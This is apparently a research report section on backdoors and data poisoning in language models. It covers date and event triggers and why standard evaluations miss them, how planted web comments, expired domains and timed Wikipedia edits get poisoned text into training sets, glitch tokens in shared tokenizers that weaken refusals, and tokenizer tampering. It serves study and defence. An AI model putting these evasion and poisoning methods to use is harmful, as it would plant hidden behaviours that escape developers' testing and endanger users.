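An attacker could also tie a backdoor to a public event, such as an election result or the collapse of a named bank. News coverage would carry the trigger to every system that processes news. Much of the comparison with dates is inferred from how deployed systems get their information, since the experiments above used dates or lengths, not events.

A date is a more precise trigger than an event. An event can activate the backdoor only after the system reads about it, which may be minutes later for an agent that monitors the news, weeks later for one that searches the web occasionally, and never for a chatbot without search. Articles about the event also stay online, so the backdoor would keep activating for months. However, an event trigger doesn't depend on the operator's settings. A model whose template still gives a 2024 date would respond to a headline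 that somebody pasted into the conversation.

Date and event triggers can both fire early. Previews, forecasts and fiction describe scheduled events long before they happen. If the event is unscheduled, the attacker has to describe it in advance, and a broad description would match too many news stories, while a narrow one might never match any. Future dates appear in contracts, calendars and mortgage schedules, so a model that reacted to any mention of 2028 would misbehave years too soon. To prevent this, the attacker would need clean examples that mention the date without meaning that it has arrived. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* suggests that models can learn such distinctions but may need many examples close to the trigger.

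Date and event triggers differ most in how thoroughly they can be tested. A tester can put every date in a ten-year span, about 3,650 days, in the prompt in turn. Zahran and colleagues screened all 1,096 days from 2024 to 2026 for each combination of model and test, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran every day of a year. A backdoor that switches on in a certain year and stays on would need only one test with a later date. Testers can't check every event because nobody can list all possible events.

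Standard testing doesn't include such a search, however. Zahran and colleagues audited eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default. When a tool applies a template that reads the clock, the prompt contains the date of the test. A backdoor set to activate next year would stay inactive in every evaluation this year unless the tester changed the date.

A search through dates can also miss a backdoor. The test has to include the kind of task the backdoor affects, since multiple-choice questions won't reveal insecure code. Ordinary variation in the answers can hide a backdoor too. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 percent of answers between right and wrong, about as many as changing the number of prompts processed at once. A backdoor that fires almost every time would stand out against this variation, but one that fires on one attempt in fifty might not.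 For an agent, the tester would also have to change the computer's clock and file timestamps, in case the agent takes the date from them.

The attacker could make the search harder by requiring a second condition, such as a certain date together with a certain tool. Wen and colleagues tried something similar with a rare word and a minimum length. After simple training, the model often responded to the word alone, even when the input was too short, because the word was a much clearer signal. The model learned to require both conditions only when the researchers added many clean examples that met just one. An attacker who combined a date with a tool but left out such examples might produce a backdoor that ignores the date, and the resulting incidents could expose it long before that date.

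## Measurements of how poisoned text gets into shared datasets

In the training experiments, researchers added the poisoned documents directly to the training data. An outsider's text would have to be collected by a crawler, stored in an archive and kept by each developer's filters. Several groups have measured parts of this process, including how much the developers' training data overlaps.

### How much text developers share

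Most of the text in open datasets comes from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) covers seven of the largest open pretraining datasets, all of which start from Common Crawl.

*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 of them, or 64 percent, had trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl, which supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3. Most developers used a filtered version that someone else had published, often Google's C4 or EleutherAI's Pile-CC, so a page planted in one of those versions would have reached every developer who used that version. The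 true share may be higher, because the developers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 disclosed nothing about their data. The review predates all of today's leading models.

The largest companies may depend less on Common Crawl. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, more recently, OpenAI have their own crawlers. These presumably visit many of the same sites, so it is unclear how much they reduce the overlap.

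Developers have become less open about their data since then. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, although the index also added new indicators and companies. The companies revealed least about their training data and computing power. A California law now requires them to publish documentation of their training data. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published theirs by 1 January 2026, in varying detail, while xAI sued to challenge the law, which sets no specific penalty.

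OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes broad categories: public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. On another page, OpenAI says its public data is "mostly collected from industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls". Neither description is detailed enough to show whether two companies trained on the same pages.

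### Same archive, different selections

Developers who start from the same archive can still end up with different text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a dataset built from Common Crawl, compares two quality classifiers on a single 2021 snapshot, one favouring educational pages and the other informative ones. Only 368 domains were among the top 1,000 for both. The Nemotron-CC team combined several classifiers to retrieve more good pages, which also gives a planted page more than one way to be selected.

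Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, measured how much the public web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi overlap. For each language, they collected the corpora, removed low-quality text and searched for near-duplicate documents that appeared in more than one corpus. In Arabic, more than 40 percent of the tokens were duplicates. The table counts each duplicated text once, and its percentages are shares of the total in the second column.

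| Language | Distinct text (tokens) | In at least two corpora | In at least four corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 177.8 billion | 54.1 billion (30%) | 8.4 billion (5%) |
| Turkish | 167.6 billion | 56.0 billion (33%) | 15.2 billion (9%) |
| Hindi | 76.2 billion | 27.1 billion (36%) | 7.0 billion (9%) |

If planted pages behaved like ordinary ones, a few of these corpora would often contain the same planted page, but most of them seldom would. The corpora aren't fully independent, though. CulturaX, for example, combines a multilingual version of C4 with another dataset, so it inherited some of its overlap with C4. There is no comparable figure for English here, and filters for other languages differ from English ones.

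Alrashed and Orabona treat a document's presence in more than one corpus as a sign of quality. Models they trained only on these shared documents did as well as or better than models trained on the best single corpus. If developers adopted this method, their training sets would become more alike, and a planted page that had passed two weak filters would count as a good document.

Training datasets can have little overlap. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes an open dataset that draws mostly on sources other than web crawls and shares less than 2 percent of pages with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains.

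Common Crawl publishes a new crawl of three to five billion pages about once a month, and developers combine several of them. According to Baack, about half of the addresses in each crawl also appeared in earlier ones. A planted page that stays online can therefore reach two developers who use different crawls.

Common Crawl takes more pages from domains that are closely linked to the rest of the web, so it may never visit a new site that nobody links to. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. Attackers therefore have a reason to change pages that crawlers already visit.

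### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show in detail how an outsider could poison a shared dataset without guessing which pages would end up in it. It described two weaknesses that make this possible.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content from those addresses. The content may have changed since the maintainers compiled the list. Domain registrations also expire, and whoever buys an expired domain controls what later users download from it. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" covers ten datasets, most of which paired images with captions. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02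 and 0.79 percent of each of the ten datasets, although the paper's table gives lower figures for some of them.

New datasets had the same problem. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for $1,000, because the maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting them and some of the domains hosting them had already expired.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests, returning only error messages. Within six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none. In a simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image 60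 percent of the time. This experiment tested image classification, so it provides little evidence about backdoors in language models.

The second weakness affects datasets that copy a changing source at set times. Editors usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps the bad edit permanently. The snapshot process works through articles in a regular order, so the team could usually estimate when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. About a third of reversions take more than an hour. The team estimated that an attacker could have placed edits in the snapshots of 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles. The share was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and the median was 8.2 percent. They edited nothing themselves, and they expected that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker far below these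 figures.

A trigger planted by buying a domain would reach only people who download the dataset afterwards, whereas one planted through an edit captured in a Wikipedia snapshot would reach everyone who uses that snapshot. But Wikipedia is a small part of modern training data, at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. At that share, an attacker who poisoned 6.5 percent of the Wikipedia documents would put about 44,000 poisoned documents in a dataset of a billion, which is still far more than the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor.

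Maintainers of six of the datasets have since added integrity hashes of their images, and Carlini and colleagues added optional hash checking to the tool that made most of the downloads they had logged. But three datasets released after the first version of their paper, including the Falcon RefinedWeb text dataset, had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot weakness.

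Neither remedy is easy to apply to Common Crawl. Web pages change legitimately all the time, so there is no trusted original to compare them with. No editor reviews the changes either.

### The path of a planted comment

Graf and colleagues considered an attacker who posts comments on many ordinary websites. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that a planted comment ends up in a finished training set. It multiplies the probabilities that a crawled page has a comment section, that text extraction keeps the comment, and that the page then passes the filters.

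Researchers sampled 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and looked for the code of common comment systems. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the published tools behind Dolma 3. The table shows their results applied to a million crawled pages.

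| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Of the pages that reach the last three steps, 5.5 percent pass all three. The overall probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent.

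The filters removed most of the pages, but they do not check for poison. They judge whole documents, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with planted ones, a difference the team did not consider significant. The team also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. The language filter removes pages that a developer of a multilingual model would want to keep, so the same comments might survive more often in that developer's data.

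Graf and colleagues argue that 0.13 percent is a lot, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. An attacker would also have to post on every page with a comment section, or about 100 million pages in a crawl of three billion.

### Attempts needed for 250 documents

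An attacker needs about n/p attempts to get n poisoned documents into a dataset when each attempt succeeds with probability p. At the 0.13 percent that Graf and colleagues measured, 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. They give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages. The upper end allows for a probability of 0.025 percent, about a fifth of the measured value. The lower end would require 0.25 percent, nearly twice the measured value, so their results don't support it.

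These numbers depend on what counts as an attempt. The calculation assumes an attacker who picks crawled pages at random, including the 96.6 percent without a comment section. If only pages with comment sections count, about 6,300 attempts would be enough. But according to an appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment sections, or about 23 percent, accepted posts without an account. If only those pages were usable, the attacker would need about 820,000 randomly chosen pages. The appendix counts more pages than the 181,857 that were sampled, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch, so the 23 percent is only a rough guide.

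The calculation omits other obstacles. Spam filters and moderators remove many comments on real sites, and the team notes that its method can't detect these protections. The crawler also has to return after the attacker has posted. Only about half of the addresses in each crawl are ones Common Crawl has fetched before, so many pages with planted comments would be missing from the next crawl, though they might appear in a later one.

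The target of 250 documents is also uncertain here because it comes from the gibberish backdoor, whose poisoned documents were more than 30 times as long as one of these comments. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. For the agent backdoor, placing even the 2,500 documents that left a faint trace in the largest model would take about 1.9 million attempts. Placing the roughly 500,000 documents used in the main agent experiment would take about 370 million attempts, or one for every eight pages of a three-billion-page crawl.

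### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use online advertising networks, which place third-party text on thousands of sites. This failed almost completely because Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and advertisements load only when the code runs. They found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, but 92.9 percent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

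The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a crawler that does run the code. Most advertising slots filled, but three-quarters of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose content doesn't become part of the page's text. About 6 percent of the slots produced text, but none of it came from an advertiser. It was either automatic topic links from Google or stray code. The result applies to automated advertising, not to sponsored articles that a site publishes itself.

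Some developers rewrite crawled pages, which is a more general obstacle to planted text. To test this, Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the quality filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Kind of poison | What they looked for afterwards | Pages tested | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 257 | 1.2% |
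| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The repeated phrase | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

In the harmful-answer case, the answers survived on 70.0 percent of pages, but the trigger usually did not. A model trained on those pages might become somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests in general, but it would have few examples linking that behaviour to the trigger.

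A trigger made of ordinary words, such as a date or a company name, might survive rewriting as well as the claims did, but the team did not test one. They also used only one model and one instruction. Rewriting protects a developer only if the rewritten page replaces the original, since a developer who trains on both still trains on the poison.

### Private crawlers and filters

HalfLife covers a single open pipeline. Graf and colleagues note that the crawlers of major AI companies may differ from Common Crawl in what they visit and how often, and that different filters would give different probabilities. A company that strips all comments from the pages it collects would keep almost none of this poison, while one that filters lightly might keep more than Dolma 3 does. Open projects are easier to study in advance because they publish their sources and tools. The team also expects planted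 text to make up a larger share of the web in languages with few pages, which could put developers of non-English models at greater risk.

Poisoned text can plant the same trigger in several companies' models even if different pages get through each company's filters, as long as each model trains on enough poisoned documents. If 190,000 attempts put about 250 comments into one company's data, they would also put about 250 into the data of any other company that crawled the same sites and let through a similar share. But a company whose filters let through a tenth as much would probably get too few.

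## Glitch tokens found in released models that share a tokenizer

Web text reaches a language model through its tokenizer as well as its training data. Developers often build the tokenizer from a separate, smaller sample of text, and many copy another developer's tokenizer. A string in a popular tokenizer is therefore in the vocabulary of several companies' models, even if they all filtered its source pages out of their training data. Some of these strings make models misbehave, although nobody planted them.

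### How a string from a web page becomes a token

Byte-pair encoding is the usual way to merge frequent character sequences into tokens. A program starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new piece and adds that piece to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, which was 50,257 for OpenAI's GPT-2 and is about 200,000 for its recent models. The shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary after the program has joined them into longer ones.

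To split a new text into tokens, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order. The model then looks up a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token occurs, and these adjustments give the embedding its meaning. If a token is in the vocabulary but never occurs in the training text, its embedding contains no information about the string it stands for.

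Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, list the GPT-2 token "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". It looks like the labels of a row of website buttons (raw, download, clone, embed, report, print) that ran together when a program extracted the page's text. If the same buttons appeared on every page of a large site, the labels would have occurred in that order thousands of times, and the merging program would have combined them into one token, as it does with a common word. Tokens are numbered in the order they are merged, so the numbers show the order in which the parts of the string were joined.

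| Token number | Token |
|---|---|
| 30897 | reportprint |
| 30898 | embedreportprint |
| 30899 | cloneembedreportprint |
| 30905 | rawdownload |
| 30906 | rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint |

The numbers are nearly consecutive because the pieces almost always occurred together and so had nearly the same counts. If a developer uses this tokenizer but trains on text from which a filter has removed the site or an extraction tool has removed the buttons, the long token never occurs in training and the model learns nothing about it. The four shorter tokens would be missing even if the training text contained the whole row of buttons, because the tokenizer would always join the row into the longest token.

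A string that one document repeats often enough can become a token, because the merging program counts occurrences rather than documents. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the public tokenizer sample for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, to trace several odd tokens to their sources. Some long ones came from a single document that repeated placeholder Latin to illustrate variable lengths in Java. Others came from one file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect, including Swiss German. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much a single document can add to the count.

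### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins found the first well-known glitch tokens by accident. They sorted the embeddings of GPT models into clusters of related tokens and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, expecting a typical member. Instead, the same few strange strings kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

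When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for "TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". To look for more, they asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. They then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that the older model seemed to get wrong, in lists of 50, and ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them. They judged 241 of these to be merely confusing, mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so made the models stall or produce something bizarre.

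The GPT-3 model's replies included claims that it could not hear the user, unrelated words, other glitch tokens, spelled-out nonsense, and insults. Its replies to the same prompt also varied under a setting that should have made them identical. The researchers guess that several continuations were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. ChatGPT first repeated "Smartstocks" as "Followers", then as "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stalled. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though the company's developer tools still offered an older model that behaved strangely.

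Many of the strings look like text from the internal pages of online shops, Reddit threads and the logs of online games. "SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, appears to be a Reddit username. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed, as a partial explanation, that such text was in the sample OpenAI used for its tokenizer but not in the more carefully chosen text it trained its models on. They could not check this against OpenAI's data.

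### Finding untrained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned the observation into a method that works on any model with public weights. Many models use one table of embeddings to read tokens and another to predict them. In the reading table, a row normally changes in only two ways. Training updates it when its token occurs, and weight decay, a routine step that shrinks weights slightly, pulls it towards zero. A row for a token that never occurs therefore ends up very short or stays near its small starting value. The indicator is the length of the row e,

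‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²),

where d is the number of entries in the row.

This doesn't work for models that use a single table for both jobs, because every prediction changes every row. In those models, however, all the tokens that are never the right answer get pushed in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference row u. They then compute

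distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖),

which is close to zero for a row that points the same way as the unused ones.

The indicator only ranks tokens by how likely they are to be under-trained, so the researchers tested the top 2 percent of each vocabulary by prompting. They used repetitive prompts that would normally make a model almost certain to produce the token, and counted the token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1 percent. On the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo model, whose training text is public, the indicator closely tracked how often each token occurred in that text. Testing all 49,575 suitable tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the top 2 percent found 175 of them.

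All 24 models tested had glitch tokens, which typically made up between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary. A few had more, such as Google's Gemma 2B, with 3,161 of 256,000 tokens (1.2 percent). These counts use a strict threshold that excludes tokens that confuse a model only some of the time.

### Who reuses whose tokenizer

Land and Bartolo tested several groups of models that share all or part of a tokenizer. Microsoft's Phi-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-J use OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer, and OLMo uses EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX tokenizer. The tokenizers of Stability AI's StableLM2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen are based on cl100k, which OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Meta added about 28,000 tokens to cl100k, and Alibaba added about 50,000.

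| Tokenizer | Model (developer) | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Tokens tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL (OpenAI) | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B (EleutherAI) | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia (EleutherAI) | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 (Allen Institute for AI) | 178 | 993 |
| cl100k, slightly changed | StableLM2 12B (Stability AI) | 138 | 1,997 |
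| cl100k, extended | Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 462 | 2,540 |
| cl100k, extended | Qwen1.5 72B Chat (Alibaba) | 2,047 | 2,968 |

The training data evidently matters a great deal. EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX tokenizer from the same dataset it used to train GPT-NeoX and Pythia, and those models have almost no under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has 178. Since only 10 tokens failed in GPT-NeoX, at least 168 of OLMo's did not fail there. By the same reasoning, at least 133 of the 200 tokens that failed in GPT-J did not fail in GPT-2 XL. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

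A few tokens fail across developers, including one string that disrupted models from four companies. "FFIRMED", a fragment of "AFFIRMED", failed in all three models with the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. "ForCanBeConverted" failed in StableLM2 and Llama 3, and Qwen failed on it or a slightly longer version. Land and Bartolo then tried such tokens on OpenAI's models, whose weights are private. All the models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Some gave a wrong string and then could not tell it from the original, and others began repeating themselves.

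These models share few glitch tokens, however. The three with the GPT-NeoX tokenizer have at most 10 confirmed tokens in common, and those with the GPT-2 tokenizer have at most 67. The true overlap may be smaller, because Land and Bartolo give only examples of the shared tokens. But an attacker would need only one shared token, and could look for candidates in an open model before trying them on a closed one.

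A developer that uses another company's tokenizer can also soon replace it. A few fragments from the tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude 2 caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which apparently had a new tokenizer. GPT-4o also came with a new one.

### Gambling advertisements in OpenAI's later vocabulary

OpenAI's new tokenizer, o200k, has a different set of strange strings. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six specialists examine its Chinese tokens of three or more characters. The specialists labelled 773 of them, or 46.6 percent, as polluted, meaning unwanted, unusual or useless in ordinary Chinese. Of these, 459 concerned online gambling and 219 pornography. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) cites an early explanation from Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton,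 that OpenAI may not have cleaned its Chinese data properly.

The likely source is spam inserted into ordinary pages. On one Chinese news page in mC4, a public multilingual dataset, the team found normal reporting in the middle and gambling phrases at the top and bottom, one of which appeared 67 times. Few Chinese phrases of several characters are repeated so exactly, so spam phrases are more likely to be merged into single tokens.

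Nine of the OpenAI models the team tested shared this vocabulary. GPT-4-turbo had the older one, in which the team found no polluted tokens. The team asked each model to explain a phrase and to repeat it exactly, and another model judged the explanations. The table compares polluted phrases with normal Chinese tokens.

| Model | Explains normal | Explains polluted | Repeats normal | Repeats polluted |
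|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (older vocabulary) | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 81.8% | 47.9% | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o3-mini | 89.0% | 30.7% | 89.6% | 33.1% |

All nine models with the new vocabulary explained fewer than half of the polluted phrases correctly and repeated between 33.1 and 60.3 percent of them. GPT-4-turbo, an older model that splits the same phrases into ordinary tokens, repeated every one. This comparison is the closest thing to a controlled test of the tokenizer's role because the text and the developer are the same, although the models differ in other ways. The averages don't show whether the nine models failed on the same phrases.

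These tokens may behave strangely for a different reason than "SolidGoldMagikarp" does. When a prompt contained one polluted token, the models tended to answer with other polluted tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned this association from the web text used for pretraining, where the spam phrases occur side by side, and that post-training didn't correct it because its data contained none of the spam.

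The team also ran a detector on other developers' vocabularies. It found 118 polluted tokens in BLOOM (1.68 percent of the long Chinese tokens), 48 in Qwen (1.00 percent), 17 in DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and 6 in Llama 3. Pollution on the scale of OpenAI's seems to have been rare, even among companies that train on Chinese web pages.

OpenAI has kept this tokenizer for years. The model card for its open-weight model *gpt-oss* describes a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens that extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the public weights to look for glitch tokens in GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word. About 936 tokens in *gpt-oss* had embeddings so small that the tokens probably never occurred in training, although many are reserved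 placeholders or single bytes.

### Newer models and a wider test

Broader tests find far more glitch tokens. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if a model failed any one of these tasks, and identified 7,895 among the 182,517 tokens in three tokenizers, about 4 percent.

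*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three tasks to ten models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Between 11.9 and 19.5 percent of the tokens in each vocabulary failed. Language models find spelling and counting letters hard even for words they otherwise handle well, so these rates don't mean that the problem has grown tenfold since Land and Bartolo's survey. Tokens that failed only the counting task made up 15 to 29 percent of the failures.

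The study is more useful for comparing models that share a tokenizer. Of Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens, 22,026 failed in the 8-billion-parameter model and 15,878 in the 70-billion-parameter one, so at least 6,148 of the smaller model's glitch tokens worked in the larger one. In Gemma 4, 48,287 tokens failed in the small E4B model and 36,045 in the 31-billion-parameter one. Among three Qwen models, the count ranged from 29,451 to 35,261. The models in each family come from the same developer and presumably trained on similar data, so the tokenizer and the data together don't determine which tokens fail.

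Tang, Qi and colleagues also repaired most glitch tokens without changing the model. For each one, they searched for another way to split the same string into tokens that the model handled well, then substituted those tokens whenever the glitch token appeared. This fixed 85.1 percent of the failures on average and broke no normal tokens. The model had usually learned enough to handle the string, and only the single token for it was defective. Each list of substitutions works for only one model, and a developer has to rebuild it after further training.

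Removing the faulty joins from the tokenizer worked much worse. In the smaller Llama 3.1 model, it repaired 36.8 percent of glitch tokens but broke 9.7 percent of normal ones. Longer words depend on the same joins, so a company that inherits a flawed tokenizer can't simply delete them. In Qwen3.8, for example, deleting the join that produces "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure".

Tang, Qi and colleagues cite posts about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens persist in the latest commercial models. The evidence for Opus 5 is weak. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes strange replies to a prompt that refers to something "below" when nothing follows. Hruss attributes the replies to the model treating the prompt as unfinished and continuing it. The prompt's words are all common, so an untrained token is unlikely to be the cause.

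### What the failures amount to

Most of the recorded failures are garbled, evasive or irrelevant text. Li and colleagues sorted the symptoms into five types and found misspellings and random characters the most common. In their leading example, an OpenAI model correctly answered a question about Nitrome, a game studio, when a space separated "The" from "Nitrome", but talked about curry dishes when the space was missing. Similarly, a model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" and a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome".

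Such mistakes matter more when software acts on the output. Tang, Qi and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested the models on three practical tasks: answering a question about a named thing, copying text exactly and completing a name in computer code. The models failed at least one task on 70.7 percent of the tokens. An agent that miscopied an account or file name could delete or overwrite the wrong one without reporting an error. If many agents built on the same model encountered the same string on the same day, they might all make this mistake.

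Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's refusals. In another test, the team inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and 23.4 percent of the answers were unsafe. With the repaired tokens, the figure fell to 6.1 percent. This is the most serious effect these studies report, but it requires someone to make a harmful request, so it would not set off many systems by itself.

Nobody chose how models respond to glitch tokens. "SolidGoldMagikarp" produced "distribute" in one OpenAI model and different nonsense in other models, and the replies changed within weeks. To cause coordinated harm with such a token, an attacker would still have to teach several models the same response through ordinary data poisoning. A shared tokenizer might make that easier, because it would split the trigger into the same tokens for every model, but none of these studies tested this.

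### Tampering with a tokenizer file

A tokenizer is also a file that developers publish and download with a model's weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation among the weaknesses in the supply chain for open models, along with malicious model files and compromised add-ons, because an altered tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split. The model would then receive tokens it had learned to associate with other text, or a safety filter using the same file might fail to recognise a forbidden phrase. Inspecting only the weights would not reveal the change, since they would be unaltered. The survey reports no experiment measuring how well this works.

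Small changes to tokenizer software can accidentally alter the input a model receives. Land and Bartolo found more than 200 tokens in OLMo's tokenizer that ordinary text no longer produced, and traced part of the problem to an incompatible change in a software library. StarCoder2's tokenizer lacks one byte, and any text containing that byte reaches the model with the end-of-document marker in its place. A mistake or malicious change in a widely used library could therefore affect models from several developers in the same week, even if no documents were poisoned and the developers didn't share a vocabulary.

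Tampering with a published tokenizer file would spread less easily. Developers who already have a copy would keep using it, unless their software downloaded the file again each time it started. A tokenizer should stay the same while a model is in use, so an integrity hash or a digital signature, both of which the survey recommends, would expose a later change. Neither would help if an attacker had altered the file before its publisher hashed or signed it.

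## Odd strings from web text that turned up in many released models

Glitch tokens pass from one developer to another through a shared tokenizer, but odd text can also reach several companies' models through the training data itself. In two known cases, people put an unusual string or phrase on the web for reasons other than an attack, and others later found it in models from competing companies. A third case, an emoji that doesn't exist, looks similar but probably has a different cause. All three cases involve released models that went through each company's own filters and post-training, which outside researchers can't reproduce, but nobody controlled how many copies of the text the models trained on.

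### The BIG-bench canary

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 test tasks for language models. A model trained on the answers will score better than it should, so the organisers put the same identifier in every task and asked developers to exclude any document containing it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) calls such an identifier a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets people check whether a model has trained on a document. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) compares it to the harmless strings used to test antivirus software and spam filters.

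The BIG-bench canary contains 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so a model that writes the right one has seen it in training or in a web search. To rule out a search, testers ask a model without web access for the string and compare its answer with the original. One tester found that Meta's chat service had looked the string up, so he switched to a site where he hoped Llama-3.1-405B could not search the web. The model gave the correct string in answer to his third question.

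According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro all reproduced the string. Counting the Llama result, models from four developers have done so. No published test seems to cover newer models. BIG-bench came out in 2022 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, so the string has lasted through several generations of models.

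A model can recite the canary without having trained on BIG-bench, because other benchmarks and blog posts about AI testing also contain it. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4 trained on BIG-bench. In tests summarised on jmason.ie, GPT-4-base, the version before post-training, perfectly recalled large portions of code for several of the 19 tasks tried, including simple arithmetic and abstract reasoning puzzles.

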